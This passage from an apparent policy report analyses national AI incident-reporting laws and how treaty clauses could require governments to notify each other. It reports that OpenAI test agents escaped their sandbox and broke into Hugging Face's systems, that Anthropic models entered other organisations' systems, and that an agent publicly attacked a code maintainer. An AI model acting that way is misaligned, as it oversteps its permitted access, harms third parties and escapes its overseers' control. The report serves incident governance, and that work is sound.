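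*House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a bill introduced in Congress in June that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, including one that would require incident reporting and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

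The most important pending bill is probably the FRONTIER Act, which House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. As introduced, it would have stopped states from placing new incident-reporting duties on developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline under which more protective state laws would survive. The change matters considerably for a treaty because the original bill would have moved towards one national system for a negotiator to describe, while the revised one would set a national minimum and let states add to it.

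The November elections improved the prospects of a federal duty to report AI incidents. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats won both houses and that Trahan's new version would expand incident reporting, though Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. President Trump can still veto a bill, and the law firm Crowell & Moring calls the scope and timing of any laws uncertain in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Meanwhile, more than two dozen House members have formed an AI safety caucus that plans to look into incidents through its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community.

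The White House Accord of September 2026 does not fill the gap, because it contains no reporting duty or deadline. Leading companies promised to find and fix safety problems, and Lee and Hedlin say the Accord seems to leave most safety testing to the companies themselves. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is designing ways for the government to receive reports of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents. The Force is not a regulator, so its recommendations will bind companies only if someone with legal authority adopts them.

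### China and the United Kingdom

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to deal with unlawful content and users who break the law, and to report both to the authorities. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude research that a company keeps in-house, so they would not cover an agent that misbehaves in a Chinese laboratory. Separate rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, a much shorter deadline than any in California or the EU. Through these reports, the government would learn of an attack by a foreign AI system on a Chinese network. The rules are less suited to cases where a Chinese developer's system damages someone else's.

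Lee and Hedlin write that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, has more recently required companies to control how models behave, make them traceable, test their safety, and protect against system vulnerabilities and loss of control. These rules should help companies detect incidents, but they do not close the reporting gap that Lee and Hedlin see in both countries.

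The Cyberspace Administration shares oversight with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Science and Technology and other bodies. The Cyberspace Administration and the Development and Reform Commission have also sent officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. Beijing could find out about an incident even without a specific reporting duty, since a Chinese company is unlikely to refuse to answer officials' questions. But officials have to know that there is something to ask about, and the first authority to learn of an incident may not be the one that runs the incident-sharing channel.

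Schwab and colleagues found sixteen UK instruments that deal with general-purpose AI. The only binding provisions are in two statutes, one on online safety and one on crime and policing, and neither places a duty on providers of general-purpose models. The AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit and has no statutory mandate. If an incident exposes personal data, data-protection law may require a report within 72 hours, but many AI incidents involve no such breach. The UK could probably offer other governments some of the best testing expertise in the world, but without new legislation it could not promise that a British developer would report an incident.

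### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most governments that might use a model clause are not home to a frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues studied nineteen such countries and territories, as well as the EU. They searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They kept laws, guidance, strategies and bills that addressed general-purpose AI or its particular risks, extracted the relevant provisions from the original texts, and asked outside experts to check the results for each jurisdiction. If a completed search found no provision on a subject, they recorded a confirmed absence, to distinguish laws that did not address the subject from laws nobody had read.

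Of 105 records on reporting serious incidents, 27 are provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting, and 78 confirm that an instrument has no such provision. The researchers tested each instrument separately, so a country with several documents that do not mention incidents can apparently account for several of the 78. The count by jurisdiction is more informative. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, and none outside the EU has a binding duty in force that requires model providers to report serious AI incidents.

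Of the 27 positive provisions, 19 state no consequence for failing to report, and only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those are in EU law, and the third applies to generative AI in Brazil's courts.

| | Provisions on incident reporting | Provisions in all four areas studied |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2 | 44 |
| Australia | 2 | 45 |
| Israel | 3 | 8 |

The number of AI provisions a country has issued is a poor guide to what it could report abroad. Only one of Britain's two reporting provisions is in operation, and it is a non-binding template that asks companies to have reporting procedures. Australia's include non-binding guidance for model providers. Israel has far fewer provisions overall, but its three on reporting are addressed to organisations that use AI and to financial firms, and two of them rely on existing channels for money laundering, terrorist financing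 and privacy. One tells financial firms to file a report if they suspect that someone has used generative AI or a deepfake. Israel could therefore pass on information about AI-assisted fraud fairly easily, but it would learn little through these provisions about a model that had escaped its developer's control.

The study probably understates existing requirements somewhat. It leaves out defence and national-security rules, which are often secret, and it would not count a duty to report only near misses, because its test for a reporting duty requires actual harm. Its categories draw partly on EU law, which helps the EU score well. An AI model also helped extract or translate 471 of the 587 records, although a researcher checked each against the original. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Chinese and British researchers, used a different method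 and reached a similar result. It examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

These gaps matter less for some notices than for others. None of the twenty countries hosts a frontier developer, so even perfect reporting laws in all of them would not reveal what happened inside a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. Such laws would help most with harm that becomes visible where people use a model, such as in a bank or a hospital. To learn what happens inside laboratories, these countries depend on American and Chinese law, or on the EU's power over companies that sell there. Schwab and colleagues suggest that a country could exchange incident data with the AI Office, and so benefit from powers it lacks.

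### Whether national law has to come first

Schwab and colleagues conclude that countries can close many of these gaps individually before any international agreement, as Lee and Hedlin want Washington and Beijing to do. The practical argument for this is strong, because if a treaty takes effect before developers have to report, a government may truthfully have nothing to send, and the other parties could mistake the lack of reports for evidence of safety.

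An international promise can rarely make a legislature act when it otherwise would not, because most treaties leave each party to pass its own legislation. France and Germany seem to be counterexamples. Neither country's domestic law requires providers to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI, but providers on their markets must do so under EU law. Unlike most treaties, however, EU law applies there directly and is backed by a regulator, fines and courts.

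Schwab and colleagues report that the eight jurisdictions in their sample that negotiated or signed the Council of Europe's AI convention took on no duty specific to general-purpose AI by doing so. The convention does not impose such a duty and is not yet in force, so this finding is not good evidence that treaties change little. It shows that signing a general AI treaty is no substitute for a specific reporting clause, but not whether such a clause would work.

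The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better test, because it required governments to declare information that private companies held. The United States ratified it in April 1997 without a law requiring chemical companies to supply that information. Congress passed such a law in October 1998, and the US did not submit its industrial declarations, due in 1997, until 2000. The treaty did prompt the legislation, but the US, which had helped bring the treaty about, was in breach for about three years. In AI, a three-year delay would span several generations of models.

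A president can sometimes act faster by using powers that Congress has already granted. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. An international commitment might have made revoking it politically harder, but a duty created by executive order is a weak basis for a lasting treaty.

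So national reporting laws must be in place by the day the treaty takes effect if notices are to start then, but they can be passed after signature. A clause could require each party to pass a developer-reporting law within, say, eighteen months, and to share whatever it already knows until then. It could also require each party to tell the others when its law is in place, so that they don't infer too much from a lack of early notices. This would suit the EU, which already has most of what it needs, and might suit the UK. The eighteen-month commitment would be the hardest part for the current US administration to accept, since it has opposed such a reporting duty even in Utah.

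## Incident clauses: which events must be notified

A treaty has to settle which incident reports a government must pass on to other states, even if developers report every incident to their own government. The main choice is whether governments must give notice as soon as something dangerous happens, such as the theft of a powerful model, or only once it causes harm. Waiting for harm produces fewer false alarms and embarrassing admissions, but other states may then learn of a danger too late to do much about it.

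### Four kinds of trigger

Drafters can use one of four main kinds of trigger or combine them. The sentences below are illustrations that no government has proposed. Each would also need the specimen clause's condition that the event affects or may affect another Party.

| Trigger | Draft sentence |
|---|---|
| Confirmed harm | A Party shall notify the other Parties when it confirms that an AI system has caused death, serious injury or serious damage to property or essential services. |
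| Always-notify list | A Party shall notify the other Parties when it learns of an event listed in Annex A, whether or not the event has caused harm. |
| Numerical threshold | A Party shall notify the other Parties when an AI incident affects more than [100,000] people, interrupts an essential service for more than [24] hours or causes losses above [amount]. |
| Pattern of small events | If a Party learns of two or more AI incidents with the same apparent cause within [90] days, it shall assess them together and notify the other Parties if their combined effect reaches the level in Annex A. |

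A harm trigger, which requires notification once an event has caused harm, is the hardest kind to dispute because someone can point to the victim. The EU's AI Act and most of California's SB 53 use this kind of trigger. But people who see a danger often don't see the harm it causes. If thieves copy a model, the developer may know about the theft within hours but never learn what the thieves did with the model.

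An always-notify list avoids this problem by naming events that are alarming in themselves. Officials only have to decide whether an event is on the list, not how bad it will turn out to be. However, the list can only include dangers that somebody has foreseen.

A numerical threshold is quick to apply once the figures are available, but it excludes events that fall just below it. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage, so an event that injured 40 people would fall short of the casualty threshold. The choice of what to count also matters, because deaths are a measure of harm, whereas exposed passwords indicate danger.

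A pattern trigger suits harm that looks minor in each case but serious in total. It needs a rule for counting cases and someone who can see them across several companies. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

### A test on ten incidents

The most direct evidence on these choices comes from *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed AI laws and the incident rules of other fields, collected 27 possible criteria and reduced them to eight. Officials would work through the eight in order, then escalate the incident to get an international response, send an alert that offers information or help, or discard the incident as needing no international action.

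| Criterion | Question | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Was AI a causal factor? | If not, discard. Doubtful cases stay in while officials investigate |
| 2. Scope | Is the system in an excluded field, such as defence? | The written framework excludes no field |
| 3. Immediate danger | Did AI give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has somebody taken a dangerous model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) without confirmed containment? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can correct or stop the system? | Any yes: escalate |
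| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess them together |
| 5. Harm | Has harm of a recognised type reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | If so, escalate |
| 6. Spread | Has harm occurred in two or more jurisdictions, or is it spreading across borders? | Escalate if harm has occurred in both, if containment needs foreign help or if the spreading harm is irreversible; otherwise alert |
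| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent harm in one country have consequences in others? | If so, escalate |
| 8. Near miss | Would an averted event have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same failure affect other developers or countries? | If both, alert; otherwise discard |

The framework therefore uses all four kinds of trigger. Criterion 3 lists events that must always be notified, criterion 4 is triggered by patterns, and criterion 5 relies on harm scores, with some levels defined numerically.

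Under criterion 7, the most unusual, officials estimate the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1. They make a separate estimate for each of four stages: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and repairing the effects on society. If control is gone for good, the later stages count as fully irreversible. Since the true figure is rarely known at first, officials start from the worst estimate that fits the evidence and revise it later. This reasoning comes from environmental economics, which holds that when damage may be permanent and its size is uncertain, keeping options open until better information arrives has value.

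The immediate-danger list borrows from the International Health Regulations, the binding rules under which countries report disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization. Countries must report even a single human case of smallpox, wild poliovirus, SARS or a new type of influenza. For other outbreaks, officials consider four questions, including whether the event is serious and whether it could spread abroad, and must notify if the answer to any two is yes. Gomez and colleagues also follow the regulations in ignoring intent. Governments must report an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate, and intent is seldom clear in the first hours of an AI incident either.

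The method for combining small incidents comes mainly from the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's rules on computer failures in finance. According to Gomez and colleagues, firms add up related incidents over a rolling six-month period, so several small failures can together count as a major one. The rules also include numerical thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, a duration above 24 hours or a cost above €100,000. For AI, the study proposes shorter periods for combining incidents: about 30 days if they shared a technical cause, such as the same model; 60 days if people were using different systems in the same risky way; and 90 days if different models had developed the same harmful behaviour.

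Financial firms can spot related failures more easily than governments could. A bank can see all its own failures, but only a central body with data from several developers could tell that their chatbots were harming people in the same way.

The researchers then walked ten real incidents through the criteria. Five escalated, two led to alerts and three were discards.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
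|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Spread across at least twelve jurisdictions |
| Security researchers found an exposed database with about 1.5 million access tokens at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
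| Chatbots from several companies contributed to psychological harm among users | Escalate | Cross-border spread, with deaths |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Hazard that could grow |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military exclusion |
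| OpenAI allegedly did not tell police about a user's violent chats before a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI was not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-made fake news | Escalate | Combined severity |
| A Russian-linked network published disinformation for AI developers' training data to absorb | Escalate | Severity |

The criteria worked best on single, severe events in which AI had a clear role, and much less well on harm that built up slowly or events that mattered mainly because of what could have happened.

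### Four ways to miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues use the results and a comparison of existing laws to identify design patterns that make governments miss incidents. One version of the study lists three patterns, and a shorter version adds a fourth.

The first pattern requires confirmed harm. The researchers would drop this requirement where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects. They add that developers see most dangers first but have the least incentive to report them, which is an argument for mandatory reporting. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest mapping who can observe each stage of an incident before choosing the trigger. This is sensible advice for treaty drafters, because a duty that starts at a stage nobody can observe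 will never apply.

Another pattern is to assess each incident alone. A single Grok image might score 2 or 3 for severity, so a government that never considered the images together would take no action abroad. But combining incidents is also difficult. The Russian campaign consisted of linked events spread over a long period, and a rolling window can expire before the next event appears. Intelligence work, journalism and media audits revealed the links. The pattern would not have been visible in AI companies' data, even if every company had shared all of it.

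Legal definitions can cause under-detection too. The AI Act counts breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights as serious incidents, but an engineer cannot measure such a breach. The researchers want regulators to agree on measurable signs in advance and test them on real cases. This would be even more useful in a treaty, because countries could otherwise interpret a phrase like "serious harm" differently.

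The fourth pattern is to look only for events with a beginning and an end, which misses ongoing problems. OpenAI estimated that around 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Since ChatGPT is available in many countries, this would meet the cross-border criterion every week. Constant emergency notices would soon stop being informative, but sending none would hide any deterioration. Gomez and colleagues propose notice when the rate rises above an agreed baseline, as financial regulators watch for unusual increases in fraud. No such baseline exists, so each developer in effect sets its own.

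The study is useful for finding gaps but is weak evidence of how often they matter. The framework's designers chose and scored the ten incidents themselves, and they say other assessors might judge some cases differently. They scored the Grok images inconsistently, giving them a combined severity of 3 in the results but 4 to 5 in the discussion. Two of the five escalations come from the same Russian campaign. Because the researchers picked incidents to cover a range of risks, the results cannot show how many notices the framework would generate each year or how many would be false alarms.

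### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, is a useful extra case because it happened after the researchers had designed their framework. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the attack began on 9 July during an internal test of OpenAI models. The AI agents left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it could identify the model involved, and that OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own. OpenAI said it had learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure.

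Both companies are based in the United States, so whether the US government would have had to notify another government depends on how the clause treats effects abroad. The breach could have affected people abroad, because on 16 July Hugging Face was still checking whether it had affected customers' or partners' data. That possibility is enough under the specimen's wording, "affects or may affect". A clause that required proof of effects abroad would probably not have applied.

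| Trigger | Would the US have had to give notice? | When |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed harm | Probably not. Nobody was reported hurt, and the known access was to some internal datasets and credentials | Never, on the known facts |
| Always-notify list | Yes, if the list included an AI system that escapes its test environment and enters someone else's systems | Once US officials learned the source, between 16 and 21 July |
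| Numerical threshold | Not if it counted casualties; possibly if it counted hours or unauthorised actions | Once somebody had the figures |
| Pattern of small events | Not for this event alone; possibly together with similar ones | After Anthropic reported its own cases |

Whether the always-notify list covers the breach depends heavily on wording. Gomez and colleagues describe one of their immediate-danger events as an AI system that has evaded its developer's control, which fits the breach well. But their detailed criterion is that the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene or shut the system down, and OpenAI could perhaps have stopped the agents if it had known what they were doing. A drafter who wants notice in such cases should say that control is lost when a system acts outside its permitted environment without the developer's knowledge, even if the developer could have switched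 it off.

If officials decided that the agents had not escaped control in this sense, the breach would probably still qualify for an alert as a near miss. With broader access, the same intrusion could have done far more damage, and the failure could clearly happen at other companies. After the breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx.

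Those three cases together might also have set off a pattern trigger. But Anthropic found them by looking back through old records, so a 90-day window counted from the date of each event could miss some of them. Counting from the date of discovery would be better. The combined harm might still be too small for mandatory notice unless the clause also took account of the danger.

Whether the numerical threshold applies can depend on what it measures. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, which is a lot of unauthorised activity, but the known damage was limited. The intrusion lasted over a weekend, so a 24-hour threshold could apply if it measured how long the agents had access, but not if it measured how long users were without a service.

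None of the four triggers would have made OpenAI aware of the breach sooner. At best, another government would have learned the source of the attack a few days before the public did. A duty based on the attack itself could have started earlier, because Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July. Drafters could make any attack that an AI system appears to have carried out on its own notifiable, even if no one yet knows whose system it was.

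The case exposes another gap in definitions. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on sale, so experts doubted whether it applied, according to a Euronews report relayed by Hardwareluxx. A Commission official thought it could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

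OpenAI's reporting shows how uncertain the duty to notify is. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, describes a report that the company may not have had to file. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes the Commission confirming that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. The article adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an event must be. A model clause can remove at least one doubt by stating that it covers events during development and testing.

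### Too many notices and too many secrets

The usual objection to wide triggers is that they would bury important notices among trivial ones. This already happens in banking, where firms must report transactions they suspect are criminal and file a great many reports because they risk penalties for missing one. US financial firms filed about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Sidhu and colleagues expect a similar burden inside AI companies, where people have to check alerts from automated monitors. A treaty would probably generate far fewer notices, since companies and governments would both filter them first, but a small ministry could still struggle with a few each day.

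The objection that notices reveal secrets to a rival is harder to answer. Model theft is especially awkward, because the state that receives the notice may have ordered the theft.

One reply is to have two tiers, so that governments would have to report a short list of grave events and could send voluntary alerts about everything else, including most near misses. The 1986 nuclear accident convention already works like this. Its parties must report certain accidents that have released or are likely to release radioactive material across a border, and they may report others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) finds a similar division within countries, where businesses typically must report and users or the public may.

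A short mandatory list would prevent most of the excess notices. It would not fully protect secrets, because the most serious events tend to be the most sensitive. The clause could let a government delay notice to a state it reasonably suspects of causing the event, as long as it tells the other parties. That exception would be easy to abuse in an agreement between two rivals, where there are no other parties to tell.

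The voluntary tier also has to attract reports. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator, and people who report may receive limited protection from penalties. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) concludes from this that reporting must be separate from liability. He also looks at drug safety, where most reports are minor and the system has to pick out the few severe ones. Voluntary reports can add a good deal. According to one analysis that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services.

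A pilot who reports a mistake gains protection and helps colleagues. But a government that reports a near miss may mainly help a competitor, so voluntary alerts are likely to work between allies and to be rare between the US and China. If near misses are the best warning of later disasters, rivals would have to make notification mandatory for at least a few of them.

Drafters should also define "near miss". A safeguard may stop an AI system as intended, or luck alone may prevent damage. The specimen clause treats both cases alike, although the second is more worrying. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet distinguish them. A narrow clause could require notice only when every planned safeguard had failed.

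### Military systems

The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and many governments would want the same in a treaty. A notice about a failed military system could reveal its existence, its target or its weaknesses. An exclusion would also make the clause easier to negotiate, because science or trade ministries could handle it without defence ministries.

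But it would leave out the cases that most worry some supporters of an incident channel. Sisson and Jiang, for example, were concerned about interference with nuclear command networks.

In the stress test, the researchers discarded the Gaza targeting case under a military exclusion, although criterion 2 as written excludes no field. They put the case's likely severity at 5, the highest in the test. Without the exclusion, they would have escalated it, and the totals would have been six escalations and two discards. They suggest referring such cases to another body and at least keeping a record of them.

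A treaty could refer military AI incidents to existing military hotlines. It could also keep ordinary military use outside the clause but require notice when a military AI system acts outside its instructions and may affect another state. The notice could be short, giving the time, the place and a statement that the action was unintended. The five recognised nuclear powers have voluntarily accepted something similar by saying that they would report accidents with nuclear weapons, which the 1986 convention does not oblige them to do. Governments should also decide what happens when an army uses a civilian model, since otherwise a state could avoid giving notice by pointing to a single military customer.

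### What evidence would settle the choice

The strongest argument for a danger trigger would be a record of severe incidents that followed recognisable warnings. Researchers could take a random sample of AI incidents, including minor ones, and work out when the developer, the government and the victims first knew something was wrong in each. If model thefts or escapes from test environments often came weeks before harm abroad, it would be hard to defend requiring notification only after harm occurs. A government could reasonably keep the mandatory list very short if such events seldom led to harm.

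It would also help if several teams from different countries independently applied the same draft clause to the same cases. Gomez and colleagues recommend exercises with a wider range of participants for similar reasons. If American, Chinese and European officials disagreed in this test about whether an AI system had escaped control, the parties would argue about definitions during a real incident.

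The flooding objection is easier to test. Two friendly governments could exchange notices under a wide trigger for six months and record how many arrived, how long officials spent on them and whether any led to action. The trial would show little about how rivals behave, since friends have less reason to hide failures from each other. The best available check on rivals may be to compare what a government reports with the incidents that victims, journalists and security researchers find independently.

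## Incident clauses: who is told, how fast and with what protection

An incident clause must also specify which governments hear about an event that meets the trigger, how soon, and what they may do with the information. The most useful precedent is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which has dealt with these questions since 1986. The US-China incident channel is the closest equivalent in AI, but the two governments have published very little about how it would work.

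### The 1986 nuclear convention

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government made no public announcement until 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. On 26 September the General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Early Notification Convention. It entered into force quickly, on 27 October, because it required only three states to accept it and then a thirty-day wait. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*, it now has 136 parties, made up of 132 states and four international organisations. The states include the US, China and 29 others with working nuclear power plants.

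The drafters drew on the IAEA's 1985 guidelines, which already covered reportable events and the exchange of information when radioactive material crosses a border. The guidelines could not impose a legal duty or provide the articles on disputes, acceptance and withdrawal that a treaty needs.

Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986, unofficial copy) covers accidents at a state's own facilities and at those of people or companies "under its jurisdiction or control". Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape, and it must be capable of affecting safety in another state. The facilities and activities covered include any nuclear reactor, waste sites, the transport of nuclear fuel, and radioactive power sources in space objects. Drafters of an AI agreement could usefully borrow the wording on jurisdiction,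 because the specimen clause in this report covers only incidents that began on a party's territory and might miss an American company's agent running in a Malaysian data centre.

Article 2 sets out the main duty in two steps. The state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA, and any state that is or may be physically affected, what happened, when and where. It must then "promptly" send them whatever information would help limit the consequences. Neither step has a deadline in hours. The duty arises when an accident happens, and the article doesn't mention when the government found out. This seldom matters for a reactor, because its operators normally notice a serious accident very quickly, but it matters a great deal for an AI agent that nobody is watching. Article 3 lets states report other nuclear accidents voluntarily.

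Under Article 4, the IAEA passes the first notice to all parties, its member states, other states that may be affected and relevant international organisations. It shares the more detailed information only on request.

Article 5 lists eight kinds of information, including the facility, the "assumed or established cause", the characteristics of the release, the weather, and the protective measures taken or planned. A government has to send only what it has at the time, but must add to it as the emergency develops. So it can't delay notice until an investigation is complete, and sending an incomplete notice doesn't break the treaty. Recipients may use the detailed information without restriction unless the sender provided it in confidence.

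A state that sends information must also answer follow-up questions from affected states, as far as reasonably practicable (Article 6). Every party must name its competent authorities and a contact point that is available at all times, and the IAEA keeps the list up to date (Article 7). Constant availability matters because an alert is of little use if nobody is there to read it.

Enforcement is weak. If talks do not settle a dispute within a year, either side can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but Article 11 lets states opt out of both, and the US and China have done so. The withdrawal rule is stricter, because a withdrawal takes effect only after a year. A government therefore cannot escape the duty by quitting on the day of an accident.

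### How states have complied

The compliance record is hard to judge because the state where an accident happens is the first to decide whether it is serious enough to report. In April 2011 the operator of the damaged Fukushima plant deliberately released more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the Pacific. South Korea complained that Japan had not warned it. Japanese officials said the water posed no significant danger to other countries. If they were right, the treaty did not require Japan to give notice.

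In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. The measurements pointed to the southern Urals, and many scientists suspect a reprocessing plant at Mayak. Russia denied that the plant was responsible, and no state reported an accident that could explain the readings. Even if Mayak was the source, Russia could argue that it had no duty to report, since the levels elsewhere in Europe were too low to harm anyone.

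These cases suggest that a vague threshold gives a reluctant government an easy excuse not to report. They also show how much the convention relies on other countries' radiation detectors. AI has no comparable network. An intrusion may leave traces only in the victim's own logs, and the victim has to know to look for them. A government that stays silent is therefore less likely to be caught, which makes it more important to state the duty to report precisely.

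### What the United States and China have agreed

The US proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US left chip export controls out of the proposal, which probably made agreement easier. Both governments announced a channel within a week.

The US and Chinese statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. Each announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese government writes "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had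 agreed to use the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes a more guarded response from China's foreign ministry, which said that China "respects the US side's wording" but did not confirm that China had adopted it.

Trump uses "SI" as another name for AI, but many researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any person. Without an agreed definition, a government that wanted to avoid sending an awkward notice could say that the system involved was ordinary software, not SI. A treaty would need one definition, or at least a sentence stating that "SI" and "AI" mean the same thing.

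The more serious weakness is that the statements establish a channel, but neither requires the governments to send a notice. The two governments have agreed on the equivalent of part of Article 7 of the nuclear convention, which covers contact points, but not yet on the equivalent of Article 2, which contains the duty to notify.

On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports him as saying that either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. This is narrower than the September wording because it leaves out an attack on one country that neither government can yet trace to a particular model. However, Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb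 in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes the dialogue as a way for the governments to notify each other of threats, which can exist before any incident.

| Question | 1986 convention | US-China channel, as described publicly |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | Accidents that could affect another state's radiological safety | "Incidents", or "serious" ones according to Bessent; no definition |
| Who receives the notice | Affected states and the IAEA | The other government; no office named |
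| How fast | "Forthwith", with details "promptly" | Swiftly, according to Bessent; no deadline |
| What to include | Eight kinds of information | Not specified |
| Use of the information | Free, unless given in confidence | Not specified |
| Contact points | Named and always available | Staffing not specified |
| After the alert | Updates and answers to questions | Not specified |

The last row may be the most dangerous omission. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack a common understanding of how to respond to a notice, so one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. An alert such as "one of our systems may have entered your power grid" could frighten the recipient if officials have not agreed beforehand what each side will do next.

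The channel also sits in an unusual part of government. China's commerce ministry, in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, places the AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, and says they had already held a first session in September. This gives the dialogue senior sponsors who meet often. But trade officials do not run networks or command forces, and a trade quarrel could interrupt the dialogue. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that a separate memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries is also planned. Drafters would have to decide which channel should carry a warning about an AI system that has entered a military network. Sisson, in VOA, argues that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders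 quickly.

As of 4 December, neither government is known to have announced a result from the November dialogue. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, but this Chinese account gives no details of the channel. Relations have since worsened. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* describes a new dispute over business conditions in China and says the two presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

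### Choosing the recipient

Drafters have three main choices of recipient. The sentences below are illustrations that no government has proposed.

| Recipient | Draft sentence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Affected state | A Party shall notify each Party that the incident affects or may affect. | The sender may not know who is affected |
| All parties | A Party shall notify all other Parties. | A sensitive weakness reaches every government at once |
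| Central body | A Party shall notify the Secretariat, which shall forward the notice to the other Parties. | Somebody has to create, fund and trust the body |

Notifying only the affected state reveals the least. This works well if an agent has broken into one identifiable network, but less well if the problem lies in the model itself. Suppose a developer finds that attackers can get a widely used model to reveal its users' passwords. Every country where people use the model may be affected, and the developer's government may not know which countries those are.

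Notifying all parties solves this but gives up secrecy. If ninety governments know about an unrepaired weakness, one may well leak or exploit it. Governments would respond to that risk by sending vaguer notices.

A central body can help smaller states that have no direct contact with Washington or Beijing, and it can notice when several governments report the same fault. But it would be a tempting target for spies. No international AI body has the IAEA's established role in receiving such notices, so a drafter who chooses this option is also asking governments to create such a body or expand an existing organisation.

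The nuclear convention combines all three by sending a short notice widely and details more selectively. An AI clause could do the same by telling all parties that an incident had occurred, which model was involved and what precautions to take, while giving the technical evidence only to the affected states. The notice to all parties might have to wait until the developer had fixed the fault, because attackers can learn where to look from the model's name alone.

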